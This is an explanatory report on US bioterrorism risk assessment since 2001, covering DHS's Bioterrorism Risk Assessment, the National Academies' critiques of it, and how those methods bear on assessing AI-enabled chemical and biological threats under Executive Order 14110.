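# How bioterrorism risk assessment methods developed after 2001 were reused for AI threats

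## What bioterrorism risk assessment is, and why AI raised the question again

Bioterrorism risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely a deliberate release of a disease agent is, which agents an attacker would probably use, and how many people it would harm. Governments use the estimates to decide which defences to pay for. The United States had studied biological weapons since the Second World War, but it began to assess the risk regularly, with explicit probabilities, only after 2001. Since 2023, government agencies, research institutes and AI companies have been asking whether AI systems make a biological attack more likely, and by how much.

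### From the anthrax letters to a standing order

In the weeks after September 11, 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. Federal work on bioterrorism began before the letters but grew a great deal afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Efforts to Address the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2011). Congress also created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to lead the country's preparation for and response to terrorist attacks.

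Two presidential directives then made assessment a standing duty of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). President George W. Bush issued the first, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10), in April 2004. Its public text, the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), called for DHS to run a "continuous, formal process for conducting routine capabilities assessments" to guide spending on research and preparedness, and a periodic senior-level review of whether the policy was working.

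Most accounts say that HSPD-10 required an assessment every two years. The public text uses only the words "periodic" and "routine", and the detailed instructions to agencies are in a classified version. In a 2008 review, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, described the directive as calling for "biennial" assessments and quoted a 2006 DHS report to that effect. The interval was presumably in the classified version, though DHS may have chosen it.

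In the second directive, the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD–18* (2007), Bush explicitly told DHS to produce a single assessment covering all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, to report its main findings by June 1, 2008, and to update them at least every two years. The directive dealt with vaccines and drugs, and it explained that the threats had to be ranked because the country could not develop and stockpile a medicine against every possible agent.

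By then DHS had delivered its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA), a computer-based comparison of 28 biological agents. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) reports that it reached the White House on January 31, 2006. The contractor Battelle had completed the work in nine months. New editions followed in 2008 and 2010, alongside chemical and combined assessments, and by 2011 DHS officials were planning to move to a four-year cycle, according to *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) put the cost of more than 20 CBRN assessments since 2004 at $70 million or more.

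### Risk, threat, vulnerability, consequence

Analysts in this field treat risk as a list of every scenario they can think of, each with its probability and consequence. With this list, they answer three questions that the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981, and that textbooks such as O'Reilly's *Risk Assessment* still cite: what can happen, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? An official DHS glossary (DHS 2010), meant to make the department's offices use terms consistently, defines risk more briefly as the potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by its likelihood and its consequences.

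In everyday use this shrinks further, to "threat times vulnerability times consequence". All three words have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech:

- Threat, for a deliberate attack, is the probability that an adversary attempts it. It depends on intent and on capability. Someone who wants to do harm but lacks the means is, in DHS's usage, an adversary and not yet a threat.
- Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, given that somebody attempts it.
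- Consequence is the damage. Assessors usually count deaths, though DHS also lists economic and psychological harm and harm to an organisation's ability to do its job.

Suppose that analysts put the chance of an attempt at 1% a year, the chance of success at 20% and the toll at 500 deaths (all invented numbers). Multiplying these gives an expected toll of one death a year. An attempt with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the same 20% chance of success and a toll of 500,000 deaths gives the same result, yet a sensible government would prepare for the two differently. The difference is clear from the list of scenarios but lost in the product, which is a good reason to ask for the list when only the product is given.

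A second problem with the multiplication is that it works best when the three factors are independent, as they are for a storm. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) uses the New Orleans levees to explain vulnerability, the chance that the protective system fails under the load the storm puts on it. During Hurricane Katrina, some levees collapsed at water levels below those they were designed for because the soil under them was weaker than the engineers had expected. The hurricane hit those weak points by chance, but a terrorist might look for them, so strengthening one defence can change the probability of an attack somewhere else. DHS acknowledges in its glossary that when human will is involved, the probability of an event may depend on the consequences.

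Some assessments leave out probability. Okutani traces this habit to 1942, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the candidate agents for biological warfare and asked what harm each could do and whether the technology for it existed. Once the wartime assessors had accepted that biological warfare was probable, they stopped estimating how likely any enemy was to wage it. They wrongly assumed that Germany had a programme. They also assumed that their enemies were working on the same agents and processes as they were, but Japan was dropping plague-infested fleas. By the end of the war the American programme had cost more than $44 million.

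People were still confusing threat with risk long after the war. In 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) formally objected to GAO's use of the word "risk" for a type of DHS study that estimates how many people a plausible attack would expose to an agent. HHS wrote that such a study evaluates a threat, not a risk, because it does not estimate how likely anyone is to use the agent.

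### An event tree with three steps

Probabilistic risk assessment is a systematic way to build the list of scenarios. Engineers developed it for complicated machinery such as nuclear reactors, where a serious accident usually takes several failures in a row and nobody wants to wait for enough accidents to estimate how often they happen. Okutani describes the 2006 BTRA as a first attempt to apply it to bioterrorism.

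Its usual diagram is the event tree, which starts from an initiating event and works forward in time, splitting at each step into the possible outcomes and giving each branch a probability. DHS's teaching example is an attack on a protected site. If guards fail to stop the attacker 10% of the time and security equipment then fails 30% of the time, 3% of attempts get through.

A tree for a biological attack works the same way. A group that has decided to attempt one must obtain an agent, produce enough of it, and release it effectively. The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real agent or group. The group has a 20% chance of obtaining the agent. If it does, it has a 10% chance of producing enough, and if it manages that, a 50% chance of releasing it effectively.

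| How the attempt ends | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The group never obtains the agent | 0.8 | 80% |
| It obtains the agent but cannot produce enough | 0.2 × 0.9 | 18% |
| It produces enough but the release fails | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 1% |
| The release succeeds | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 1% |

The probabilities of the four endings add up to 100%. Every probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it. The 10% is the chance that a group that already has the agent produces enough of it, so using the chance for groups in general would be a mistake.

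To turn the tree's 1% into a risk, the analyst also needs the chance that some group makes the attempt in a given year and the number of deaths a successful release would cause. If those are 5% and 1,000, the expected toll is 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000, or half a death a year. In the shorthand, the 5% is the threat, the 1% is the vulnerability and the 1,000 is the consequence. According to GAO, DHS's software does this calculation for millions of hypothetical attacks, varying the likelihoods and the consequences.

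The arithmetic is simple, but the 20%, 10% and 50% are hard to estimate. An engineer can find out how often a type of pump fails by observing many pumps, but large biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data. The Congressional Research Service identifies two difficulties, which are that these events combine high consequences with low frequency and that the adversary can adapt to successful defences. Analysts therefore rely on subjective probability, which DHS defines as a personal judgement, or "degree of belief", about how likely an event is. They get these judgements from specialists through procedures called expert elicitation.

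Specialists can disagree widely about the risk of bioterrorism, and the Congressional Research Service contrasts two of their views. A commission set up by Congress concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that they were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The Scientists Working Group on Biological and Chemical Weapons warned against slanting public health policy towards "an exaggerated threat of bioterrorism". Too few attacks had occurred for their frequency to show which view was right.

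### Baseline risk and uplift

DHS defines baseline risk as the current level of risk with existing protections in place. Analysts estimate it first so they can see how much a proposed defence would reduce it. In the debate about AI, the baseline is the estimated risk without the AI system, and analysts ask how much the system adds.

The usual measure of that addition is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with other available tools alone. The comparison is with other tools because people could use those without the AI system. Suppose researchers ask three groups of 100 novices to attempt a harmless stand-in for the middle step of the tree above. Two succeed unaided, ten with a search engine, and twelve with both a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is two people in a hundred. Comparing the third group with the unaided group would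 give ten in a hundred, but eight of those are due to the search engine.

Even a correct comparison can sound large or small, depending on whether it is stated in absolute or relative terms. An increase from 10 people in a hundred to 12 is an absolute increase of two percentage points and a relative increase of a fifth. DHS makes much the same distinction between absolute and relative risk, and cautions that a relative figure is meaningful only when compared with others constructed similarly.

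Uplift on a task is also very different from risk. If the 12% replaces the 10% in the tree, the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 1% to 1.2%, and the expected toll rises from 0.5 to 0.6 deaths a year. This assumes that the chatbot helps with only one step, that the novices in the trial resemble the people who would really try, and that the number of attempts stays the same. If easier access to advice tempts more people to begin, and the chance of an attempt doubles to 10% a year, the expected toll is 1.2 deaths a year. Most of that increase comes from the higher chance of an attempt, which no trial with volunteers can measure. A developer who tests only what its model can do leaves out that chance, as the committee of 1942 did, although the resemblance is not evidence that anybody copied the committee.

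### The question returns

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both could discuss biology at length, in plain language, with anyone who asked. The fear that dangerous knowledge would spread was much older. The White House had warned in 2004 about "the spread of expertise to create modified or novel organisms", and in 2008 a National Research Council committee wrote that bioengineering was now within reach of small terrorist groups and even of deranged individuals. The chatbots could now explain the subject and answer follow-up questions, but nobody could say at first whether this gave a would-be attacker much that a library and a search engine did not. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI might be misused to develop chemical, biological, radiological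 and nuclear threats.

Like DHS after 2001, the people who took on this question had to assess a rare and possibly catastrophic event with few past cases to count and an opponent who can think. They also had two decades of methods to draw on, along with published reviews of those methods' flaws. In 2008 the National Research Council's committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the BTRA until it corrected the deficiencies. This report examines which of these methods people reused for AI, who reused them, and whether the known flaws remained. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of reuse, since risk analysts of every kind talk about baselines and threats. A legal mandate, a contractor who worked on both problems, a specialist who moved from one to the other, or a citation is much better evidence.

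## The DHS Bioterrorism Risk Assessment and what the National Academies found

DHS classified its 2006 assessment as secret and released only parts of it, so most of what the public knows about the model comes from the scientists who reviewed it. The fullest account is the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 review. In a technical review of the draft, DHS (2008) disputed some details in that chapter but not its description of the model's overall design.

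### From 28 agents to one ranking

Battelle, a research contractor in Columbus, Ohio, built the model for the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), a DHS centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The officials who would use the results told DHS that they expected lists of agents grouped by risk, which they could compare with existing defences to look for gaps and move money. So DHS designed the model to rank agents. The method drew on nuclear safety analysis, and DHS cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1991 study of severe accidents at five American power plants.

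Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, count 27 natural pathogens and one engineered strain among the 28 agents. Battelle ran a 17-stage event tree for each agent. Twelve stages cover the attacker's actions and choices, such as how often to attack, what kind of target to hit and which agent to use. The other five cover the authorities' chances to intercept or detect the attack. The model assigns probabilities to every stage, including the attacker's decisions.

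With four possible attack frequencies, eight types of target and 28 agents, the tree has 896 branches after three stages, and after all 17 it could in theory have about a billion. Many branches share a probability, but the National Academies found that experts still had to supply at least 5,448 distinct probabilities per agent. Many paths also stop early because the attacker fails to make the agent or the authorities intercept him. One agent's tree had only 1,184 scenarios, while the largest had 192,928.

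Groups of specialists agreed on an expected value for each probability, sometimes with low and high figures, and the analysts turned these into a range. According to the National Academies, most of the specialists in 2006 worked for Battelle. DHS says that intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities for terrorists' decisions. Both may be true, since the tree needed both technical estimates and judgements about intent.

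The software then worked through the agents one at a time:

1. It assumed that the attackers had chosen this agent, setting the probability of that choice to 1.
2. It drew a value for every uncertain probability at random from the experts' range and solved the tree with those values.
3. It gave each scenario a spread of possible death tolls and weighted the tolls by the scenario's probability.
4. It repeated the draw 500 times (statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation) and recorded the average toll along with a low and a high estimate, the 5th and 95th percentiles.
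5. It merged the 28 sets of results, weighting each by the experts' probability that attackers would choose that agent.

The death tolls in step 3 came from a separate consequence model. For each type of attack, it estimated how much agent the attackers released, how efficiently the agent reached people, how far any infection spread and how much medical treatment helped. Its inputs came from expert opinion and published research; DHS says it drew the figures for infectious diseases from more than 2,800 articles. The model sorted the results into ten bins, each with an upper limit ten times that of the bin below. DHS left out some of the uncertainty about consequences because including it required too much computing. The ranking counted only deaths, although DHS also assessed illness and direct economic cost.

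An agent's risk is the sum of contributions from a great many scenarios, each of them tiny. Once attackers have chosen an agent, a typical scenario has a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more. At that probability, a scenario that would kill 30,000 people adds three millionths of a death to the expected total.

The last step was to "normalize" the results by dividing each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so that the shares add up to 1. The table shows steps 5 and 6 with invented numbers for three imaginary agents.

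| Agent | Expected deaths if attackers use it | Chance that they choose it | Deaths × chance | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.5 |
| B | 120 | 50% | 60 | 0.3 |
| C | 100 | 40% | 40 | 0.2 |

The 2006 chart showed only relative figures, like those in the last column, with a vertical line for each agent marking the uncertainty. The review committee objected that the chart left out the absolute size of the risk. DHS replied that senior officials had asked for relative figures.

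The third column strongly affects the ranking. If the experts cut the chance for A from 10% to 2% and give the difference to B, A drops from first place to last, although nothing about the agent has changed. In the real assessment, the three agents that the experts thought most likely shared about 80% of the probability. The committee wanted DHS to print those probabilities on the chart because a reader of the executive summary could not find them.

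DHS also used the model to rerun the ranking for very deadly attacks only, and to produce separate priority lists for research and for the development of medicines. It listed "critical knowledge gaps", such as terrorists' preferences and the properties of the agents, separately from weaknesses in the country's defences. Unlike fixing a weakness, closing a knowledge gap reduces only the uncertainty about a risk, not the risk itself.

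Alongside the event tree, DHS ran a simpler multi-criteria analysis, which scores each agent on several criteria and combines the scores. DHS says this analysis confirmed 75% to 80% of the event tree's priorities. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so if both methods relied on the same specialists.

### The review and its change of verdict

In 2006, DHS asked the National Academies to review the method. Gregory Parnell, a professor of systems engineering at West Point, chaired the committee. DHS wanted advice on how probabilities might change as terrorists and health officials adjusted to one another. It wanted to know how to improve the consequence model, handle large uncertainties, and make the tool more transparent and usable. DHS also asked whether the method would work for engineered agents and for chemical or radioactive threats.

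The committee met on August 28 and 29, 2006, with representatives of DHS, NBACC, Battelle and the White House Homeland Security Council. It issued its first findings electronically that November, and they appeared in print as the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007). The committee had worked only from briefings because it had not received the assessment in time. It asked DHS to state the long-term purpose of the analysis, improve its treatment of intelligent adversaries, and give more attention to managing risk as opposed to measuring it. To improve the treatment of adversaries, it suggested adding red teams, which play the attacker, and models that treat attacks as decisions.

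The committee found the method mostly consistent with accepted practice in nuclear and chemical safety and encouraged DHS to build on it. It also warned that its final report might modify these conclusions.

The final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, came out in September 2008 and was much harsher. The National Research Council explains that receiving the full 2006 report and holding further meetings had significantly changed the committee's view. The final report described mathematical mistakes, excessive complexity, and a basic error in treating terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms. It made 13 recommendations.

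| No. | What the committee told DHS to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Define every technical term in an explicit risk lexicon |
| 2 | Estimate terrorists' decisions with methods that treat them as intelligent adversaries |
| 3 | Ask experts for single probabilities, not distributions of probabilities |
| 4 | Stop normalizing the results |
| 5 | Drop the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks, and merge others |
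| 6 | Put more emphasis on risk management |
| 7 | Document the mathematics and all data sources well enough for peer review |
| 8 | Build a decision tool that can test new assumptions quickly |
| 9 | Find a way to assess new and poorly understood threats rapidly |
| 10 | Make the model of disease spread as simple as existing knowledge allows |
| 11 | Count economic, environmental and agricultural losses as well as deaths and illness |
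| 12 | Explore other models of intelligent adversaries in addition to event trees |
| 13 | Not use the BTRA as a basis for decisions until the deficiencies are corrected, and appoint an independent panel to oversee the work |

The committee added that DHS should not extend the method in its current form to chemical and radioactive threats. All its members agreed that the country needed an improved BTRA as a more credible basis for decisions. The committee also said that DHS had made an important contribution by setting out the structure of an attack and identifying the agents to assess.

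The committee asked DHS to add other models to its event trees (recommendation 12) and to shorten the tree (recommendation 5), rather than abandon event trees. The shorter tree would leave out the stage for attack frequency, so the model would estimate the risk from an attack once somebody has decided to attempt one. DHS would then need another source for the chance of an attempt in a given year, a drawback that the report's summary does not discuss.

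### What DHS said in reply

In January 2008 the National Academies gave DHS a draft of its report to check for classified material. DHS staff also checked the science and reported "significant scientific and factual inaccuracies", but they called most of the conclusions in the interim and final reports actionable and technically supported, and said they had already acted on several. They objected to recommendation 13, which they did not think followed from the rest of the report.

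DHS did not understand why the verdict had changed so much when many of the recommendations were the same. It read the interim report as calling the method "adequate but incomplete". According to its security records, DHS sent the full 2006 assessment to Parnell, another member and the National Academies' headquarters on October 16, 2006, two weeks after giving the two members time to read it in Columbus. DHS says this was at least three months before the interim report, but it is counting to the printed edition of 2007. The electronic version came out in November 2006, about a month after DHS sent the documents. The two members could probably have raised some of their concerns earlier, but that does not make the later concerns wrong.

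DHS also complained that it had asked only for a review of method, but more than a third of the recommendations dealt with the assessment's scope, which the White House had set. The complaint is fair for some of them, such as the emphasis on risk management. It is less convincing for recommendation 11, on economic and other losses, because DHS had explicitly asked the committee to improve its models of economic effects.

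The draft rested recommendation 13 mainly on recommendations 2, 4, 10 and 11, and DHS contested all four:

- On adversaries, it said that the intelligence analysts had already taken terrorists' aims into account, and it cited a poll of risk experts to show that the use of event trees for terrorism was at least open to debate.
- On normalization, it said that it had explained the step to the committee and could undo it at the "push of a button".
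- On disease spread, it said that the committee had reviewed a model proposed for 2008, not the one used in 2006.
- On wider losses, it said that it was already adding them, as the committee knew.

The committee had also claimed that mathematical mistakes had corrupted the results. DHS searched the draft for them and found three candidates. It attributed two to misunderstanding and admitted the third, a wrong formula for repeated attacks, but said this error did not affect the published ranking because it cancelled out when the results were normalized.

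That defence works for the ranking, but it would not work for absolute numbers, which the committee wanted DHS to publish. The reply seriously weakens the claim of widespread errors, but it does much less to answer the complaint that the model was too complicated for outsiders to check or for officials to use. DHS said that solving the tree took only minutes and that calculating consequences took most of the computing time. But speed was only part of the problem, since according to the interim report an official who wanted to try a different assumption had to go through an analyst and wait.

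DHS sent its objections to the National Academies before the final report came out. The published summary still says mistakes had corrupted results, and the main sentence of recommendation 13 is identical to the one DHS had quoted from the draft.

In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, a web page last changed on October 2, 2008, DHS thanked the committee and promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future editions, which left DHS to decide which recommendations qualified. The page links to the technical review and to a letter from Under Secretary Jay Cohen that lists technical concerns.

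### Later editions and other weapons

The committee finished deliberating in May 2007, so it saw only the plans for the 2008 edition. These included more agents (among them engineered ones and threats to agriculture), more consequence models, a wider pool of experts and some of the uncertainty that DHS had left out in 2006. The National Academies instead recommended less detail, because so many of the inputs were already assumptions.

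By the time DHS wrote its rebuttal, it had added indirect economic effects, environmental effects and agricultural losses to the 2008 edition and corrected the formula for repeated attacks. A member of the committee had helped it change how it calculated relative risk, but the results were still relative. DHS had also budgeted for work on decision-based models of terrorism in fiscal year 2009.

Parnell and colleagues, five members of the committee writing in their own names, said that none of the changes in the 2008 edition would alter the committee's assessment of the method. This is plausible because DHS had extended what the model covered, while the committee had mainly objected to its complexity and to how it represented attackers. But the committee had not reviewed that edition, and Parnell and colleagues did not give a point-by-point comparison.

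DHS also changed how it worked with other agencies. For the 2006 edition, it had consulted outside experts as needed. HHS officials told GAO that DHS had asked them for comments only after it had a draft, and DHS said it had been short of time. Afterwards, DHS set up a standing working group for each assessment, with specialists from several agencies who met every one to three months to examine results, ask for special studies and comment on drafts. A separate group from the intelligence agencies reviewed the threat data. DHS had no written procedures for any of this, and its officials told GAO that cooperation depended on personal relationships.

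DHS also applied the approach to other weapons. By 2011 it had separate terrorism risk assessments for biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear attacks, and an integrated one covering all of them. GAO counted seven such reports since 2004, with more due that year. The committee had advised against extending the BTRA in its 2006 form to chemical and radioactive threats, but a 2007 White House order left DHS little choice about producing an integrated assessment.

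### The 2010 review of all DHS risk analysis

Congress asked the National Academies for a broader review of risk analysis throughout DHS. A new committee examined six models and processes, including the BTRA, the analysis of natural hazards, the protection of infrastructure such as power and transport networks, and the formulas for distributing homeland security grants. In its 2010 report, the National Academies concluded that only the methods for natural hazards were adequate to support decisions. It rejected the others on the grounds that nobody had tested their validity and reliability. This left open whether their results were correct, which is a serious problem for a department that distributes money partly based on them.

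The committee described how tested methods assess the risk of floods and earthquakes. Engineers use decades of river records and older geological evidence to estimate how often a flood of a given size will occur. They can model whether a levee will hold and later compare the predicted damage with what happened, and the limits of their models are well known. The National Academies note that estimates in mature fields are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more, but these methods are adequate because analysts can say how uncertain the estimates are.

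Terrorism has no comparable record. Threat, vulnerability and consequence are often interdependent for terrorism, so the committee told DHS not to simply multiply them. It still considered the three terms a sensible way to organise information. It recommended replacing fixed probabilities for attackers' decisions with models in which those probabilities change as the defender acts or learns more.

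The committee found the same difficulties in other parts of DHS. Expert panels' judgements of threats to infrastructure depended on which experts were available, and analysts needed to record the experts' assumptions and disagreements. In its grants programmes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. Most programmes weighted threat at 20% and consequences at 80%, and consequences depended mainly on population. The committee concluded that the formula came close to using population as a substitute for risk. It told FEMA to say so openly, but thought the programmes were reasonably well run given the political constraints.

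DHS told the committee that it was addressing most of the 2008 recommendations on the BTRA. The committee called the response incremental and said that much deeper change was necessary. The planned changes would do little to reduce the model's complexity, and the model still needed far more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of biological terrorism could support. Its complexity also prevented anyone from validating it or properly testing how its results changed with its assumptions. Two committees had now reached much the same conclusion, but the second relied partly on the first's work, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

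The 2010 committee also looked for causes. It suspected that DHS had kept the old models of the organisations Congress had combined to create it, and had never designed new ones for terrorism. It found little evidence that DHS had considered whether it needed new ones. It also found that DHS depended heavily on contractors and needed enough specialists of its own to direct them. Many of the committee's recommendations were ordinary scientific practice, such as documenting the models, publishing small worked examples and letting outside experts review them. The committee advised "only low confidence" in most DHS risk analyses until DHS corrected the faults.

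The committee also opposed combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk. It recommended comparing them side by side, using units suited to each. It was more hopeful about comparing defences, since an investment such as a stronger hospital system might help with both.

### Who used the results

In 2012 GAO examined whether and how DHS had used its CBRN assessments in its 12 plans for responding to CBRN attacks. The assessments had directly informed two plans, because the planners thought them more accurate than DHS's earlier assumptions. For seven more, officials said they had used the assessments as background but had no documents to show how. The planners had not used the assessments for the remaining three, and for two of those, officials did not know the assessments existed.

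GAO also chose seven defensive capabilities, such as detection systems, as examples. DHS had drawn directly on the assessments for one of them, BioWatch, its programme for detecting biological agents. It had used the biological assessments to confirm that BioWatch could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk. Officials said the assessments had partly informed five other capabilities, but they could not document this for three of them. The seventh did not need the assessments. GAO had not chosen the seven to be representative, so the proportions are weak evidence about DHS as a whole.

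In recommendation 13, the National Academies had told DHS not to base decisions on the BTRA, and DHS had defended its value to decision makers. Yet in many cases GAO could not establish whether the department's assessments had influenced any decision. GAO's explanation was that DHS had no written procedures for when and how staff should use the assessments, though low use might also mean that officials distrusted the results.

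GAO recommended written guidance, and DHS agreed. In April 2016 DHS officials told GAO that they had put the guidance on hold indefinitely while they worked on a new project to estimate how much each defensive programme could reduce risk. They had identified 102 programmes that might affect the risk from these weapons. The project was at an early stage, but it was closer to what the 2008 committee had wanted because it connected the assessments to spending decisions. GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

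The BTRA kept one regular use, in planning laboratory work. According to a later GAO report, DHS officials looked for facts about agents that were very uncertain and strongly affected the model's estimates of consequences, and NBACC planned research to fill those gaps. A model does not need to be as reliable for planning research as for dividing a defence budget, because a mistake wastes some laboratory time and the new data can improve the next edition. DHS officials said the research had updated the data on eight agents since 2010.

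## Executive Order 14110 and the route from homeland security to AI

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the development and use of AI, in October 2023. Section 4.4 addressed the danger that people would use AI to make CBRN weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons" (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the main task to DHS, which had produced the BTRA, and required the Department of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies, whose committees had twice criticized DHS's methods. The institutions were therefore largely the same as in 2006, but it is harder to establish whether they reused the methods.

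### What Biden asked for

| Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DHS, consulting the Energy Department and the White House science office | Evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and report to the President | 180 days |
| Defense Department | Sign a contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity | 120 days |
| White House science office | Set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 180 days |
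| DHS | Develop a way to stress-test the screening, then report on the results every year | 180 days after the framework |

For its evaluation, DHS had to consult experts from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and outside organisations that test models. It had to tell the President which types of AI model might present CBRN risks, and recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, release and use.

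President Bush had ordered regular assessments in 2004 and 2007. Biden asked DHS for one report on AI and did not require updates. This was an odd choice, since AI companies release new models every few months, while the pathogens in the BTRA change very little between editions. The only recurring duty section 4.4 gave DHS concerned how companies that sell synthetic DNA screen customers and their orders.

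Biden also asked DHS a narrower question than the one behind the BTRA. He told it to evaluate "the potential for AI to be misused", not how likely anyone was to misuse it or how many people would die. In the DHS glossary's terms, he was asking about capability, which is one component of threat, and leaving out intent, vulnerability and consequence. DHS could have added them, but the wording did not require it to.

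The National Academies' study had a wider scope. It had to cover how AI could increase biosecurity risks, how AI could reduce them, and the use of government-held biological data to train models. The Secretary of Defense could add other concerns about AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms).

### The DHS report of 2024

On April 29, 2024, DHS (2024) announced a report by its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office and published a fact sheet. The full 24-page report came out only in June, according to the news site MeriTalk. FedScoop reported in *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* that publication followed "apparent suggestions from presidential advisers".

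Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said that DHS had worked with experts in AI and CBRN, the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, academia and third-party evaluators, without identifying the companies or scientists. His list is nearly identical to the one in Biden's order, which confirms that DHS followed instructions.

The office concentrated on chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran it, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI was further along in those fields and that some models already included chemical and biological information. The Energy Department, which specialises in nuclear matters, was writing a separate classified report.

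DHS concluded that public AI tools could make it easier for people to find information about chemical and biological weapons. It was also concerned about "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers use remotely and perhaps anonymously. It found that AI companies took different approaches to safety, that not all of them had access to CBRN experts, and that existing rules on chemical and biological security had known gaps.

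DHS found high failure rates, false statements and doubtful data in some current chemical and biological AI models, but expected accuracy to improve, Axios reported in *DHS* (2024). Callahan told Nover that she had become "more sanguine" after studying the subject, because physically making a weapon remained hard. DHS also expected AI to help defenders spot signs of an attack, trace an agent to its source and monitor compliance with weapons treaties.

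Its recommendations included:

- criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases on which developers could train AI
- graded release of source code and of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves
- a standard framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards
- sets of test questions with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses"
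- training in CBRN threats for the people who test models, provided that they pass background checks or get security clearances
- identity checks on customers of high-risk tools, and legal protection for people who report problems

FedScoop could not tell from the report what the test questions and thresholds would involve. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulation, but Callahan told Nover that her office was not asking for new legal powers "in the first instance". She preferred to use existing laws, such as export controls, and voluntary commitments by developers.

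DHS described the risk without numbers in the passages that journalists quoted. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the department wrote that AI might change the threats "by influencing the means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack". The accounts by Nextgov, FedScoop, MeriTalk and Axios contain no probabilities, no ranking of scenarios and no reference to the BTRA, and neither does the department's announcement. Callahan described such attacks to Nover as "low probability, but high impact".

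All this suggests that DHS reasoned qualitatively, but it does not prove it, because reporters seldom write about method and the office could have consulted classified assessments without saying so publicly.

If DHS reasoned this way, it avoided the mathematical faults of the BTRA, because nobody had to supply thousands of probabilities or normalize them. DHS also gave much of its attention to managing the risk, as the National Research Council had advised in 2008. But the press accounts do not mention any estimate of how much risk each measure would remove. Without one, an official who could afford either closer oversight of cloud labs or better training for testers would not know which to choose.

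### The National Academies' study of 2025

The Defense Department commissioned the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Its committee examined tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Although general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude had caused much of the alarm in 2023, the committee excluded them except as a possible future interface to these tools.

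The main question was whether such tools could help someone design an agent capable of causing an epidemic. The committee added smaller, local threats on its own initiative. It used the symbol ∆AI for the uplift from these tools, which it assessed qualitatively.

The committee looked for uplift in each of the four steps of biological engineering, which are designing something, building it, testing it, and learning from the result. Engineers repeat these steps until they get what they want. The committee found the most uplift in design, where AI can suggest ideas and find patterns in large datasets, and some in learning from results. AI does not necessarily make it easier to build and test a design in a laboratory, though better automated laboratories might change that.

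The committee then judged three harmful uses:

| Harmful use | What AI tools could do, according to the committee | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Designing simple biomolecules such as toxins | Tools could already do this | The harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Tools might model some features related to virulence | Too little data, and biology that is hard to model |
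| Designing a new virus from scratch | No available tool could do this | No known dataset could train such a tool |

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. This result weakens the committee's general finding about new viruses. It does not show that AI can design a human pathogen, because these viruses do not infect people and the researchers used a well-studied natural virus as a template.

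The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy in which officials would decide in advance which developments should prompt a new assessment. For example, if scientists establish clear links between the genetic sequences of viruses and the severity of disease, officials should test whether AI models can predict severity. The committee considered new data the earliest warning sign, because developers need large, reliable datasets before they can train capable models. It wanted the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to develop the strategy.

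The if-then strategy handles ignorance very differently from the BTRA. DHS asked specialists for a probability even where they had little to base one on, whereas the if-then strategy requires only agreement on what would change the assessment. But somebody still has to watch for those changes and decide when a link is "clear" or a dataset "robust", and such judgements can be as subjective as a probability.

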